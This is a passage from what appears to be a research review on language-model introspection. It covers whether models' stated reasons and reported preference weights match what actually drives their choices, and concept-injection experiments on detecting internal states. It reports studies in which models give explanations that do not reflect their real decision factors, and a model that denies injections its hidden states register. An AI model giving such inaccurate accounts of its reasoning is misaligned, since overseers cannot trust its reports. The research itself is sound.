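Only the first method gives each option a value of its own, and the choices alone can't show which one a model uses.

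### The reasons models give

A model's stated reason matched the attribute that best explained its choice in 61.0% of Freedman and Toni's cases. The 25% expected from guessing among four attributes is the wrong comparison, because a model can give a sensible-sounding reason by naming an attribute on which its chosen option is better, and often there is only one.

We can estimate how often a language model would match the fitted model's top attribute just by naming one of the chosen option's advantages at random. If the levels were drawn evenly, an option in these problems would have one advantage over the other in 56% of cases, two in 36% and three in 8%. Random naming would then match in about 59% to 77% of the cases where the fitted model predicted the choice correctly, depending on how often the language model chooses the option with more advantages. A match would be almost impossible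 where the fitted model predicted the wrong choice, so the overall rate would be roughly 48% to 62%. The observed 61.0% is therefore not clearly better than random naming. GPT-5-mini's 78.2% with thinking is better, so its reasons seem to contain some information about what drove its choices.

A second method did no better overall. Freedman and Toni asked the same models, in a new conversation, to score from 0 to 1 how decisive each difference was. The highest-scoring attribute matched the fitted one in 61.3% of cases.

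When the fitted weights and the model's explanation disagree, the weights could be the ones that are wrong. To check, the researchers took 314 such cases and set one attribute to "medium" for both options. Doing this to the attribute with the largest fitted contribution changed the choice in 59.6% of cases, compared with 30.6% for the attribute the model had named. Some of those changes would have happened anyway because the models' answers vary, but the difference is good evidence that the fitted weights were usually the better guide to what the choice depended on.

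### Asking for weights that researchers put there

In ordinary choices, a model could use common sense to guess how much weight it gives each attribute, since most people want a low rent. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, prevented such guesses by training random preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and randomly drew a weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The training data included 50 of each character's choices but not the weights.

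The researchers then fitted weights to the models' new choices. The fitted weights correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. They did not let the models state a choice in these conversations, because the models could have inferred the weights from it.

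| Correlation between reported weights and the weights used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, asked about the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices only | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers trained the models to report the weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half. This training also improved reports about preferences that the experiment hadn't created. For new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the smaller model. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80.

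These correlations show that the reports contain information about the weights, but not necessarily about their size. If the true weights were spread evenly from −100 to 100, a model that got every direction right (such as "low ceilings count in favour") but always reported the same strength would have a correlation of about 0.87 between its reports and the true weights. A correlation of 0.54 could come from a model that got about four in five directions right and still reported the same strength every time.

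Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open models, whose internals they could examine. They trained adapters, small sets of extra parameters added to a model's layers. Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters all learned to choose by the new trade-off weights, but only the largest began to report them accurately. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reports correlated negatively with the weights the models used, and the researchers can't fully explain why.

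The 32-billion-parameter model learned to choose according to the intended weights long before it could report its weights accurately. A third of the way through a 3,000-step training run, its choices already followed the intended weights with a correlation of 0.82, but the correlation between its reports and its choices was only 0.25. By the end, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. A model can therefore apply a consistent set of weights and still describe them badly, so a wrong explanation is poor evidence that it had no stable trade-off. Among the Gemma-4 models, too, only the larger of the two sizes tested gave accurate reports, but without the delay.

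The researchers suspect that a model can report its preferences only if it stores them early enough in its layers for its existing language abilities to use them. When they switched off the adapters layer by layer, the effect appeared five or six layers earlier in the later version of the Qwen model than in the version with poor reports. A 14-billion-parameter model failed to report accurately when they trained all 40 of its layers, but its reports were much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training only later layers never produced this improvement.

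They then tested whether accurate reports depend on the same parameters as the choices. For 32 new characters, they trained one adapter on top of the early version and one on top of the later version. They estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choices and to reports. The average similarity between the two sets of estimates was 0.34 in the models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others, where 1 would mean identical patterns. Switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task also restored the other, and this took 8 to 12 times fewer parts in the models with accurate reports than in the others.

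This is decent evidence that the accurate reports drew on the same stored preferences as the choices, rather than on a separately learned description that happened to be right. The method can't yet check a particular report, because the two groups of models overlap. Across 100 characters within one model, the similarity measure correlated with report accuracy at only 0.197.

### Reports about the current answer

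Reporting a stored preference is different from observing a decision as it happens. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have given the models a tendency to describe the new weights correctly without any "looking inward". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) distinguishes stored self-knowledge from monitoring of the model's current internal states. A model could correctly report that it favours short commutes even if it answered a particular question from a memorised pattern. To tell us whether it had compared two flats in that run, it would need access to the process that produced its answer.

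Researchers test for this kind of access by injecting a vector for some concept into the model's hidden states and asking the model whether it notices anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes detected the injection and named the concept, but cautions that the rest of the model's description may be invented. Failures are also common. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the model reported an injection in fewer than 32% of trials for 258 of the 500 concepts tested.

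The successes are also ambiguous. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the hidden states unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could tell injections from normal trials, but they often called these prompts injections too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably distinguish the prompts from injections. The models may have been detecting that something was unusual, without any specific access to their hidden states.

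A model can also fail to report information that its hidden states contain. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model normally denied that anything had happened, although the logit lens showed clear signs that it had detected the injection, which faded in the last layers. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. A model's answer to "Did you compare both restaurants?" could depend just as much on the rest of the prompt, and nobody has yet checked such answers against a known comparison.
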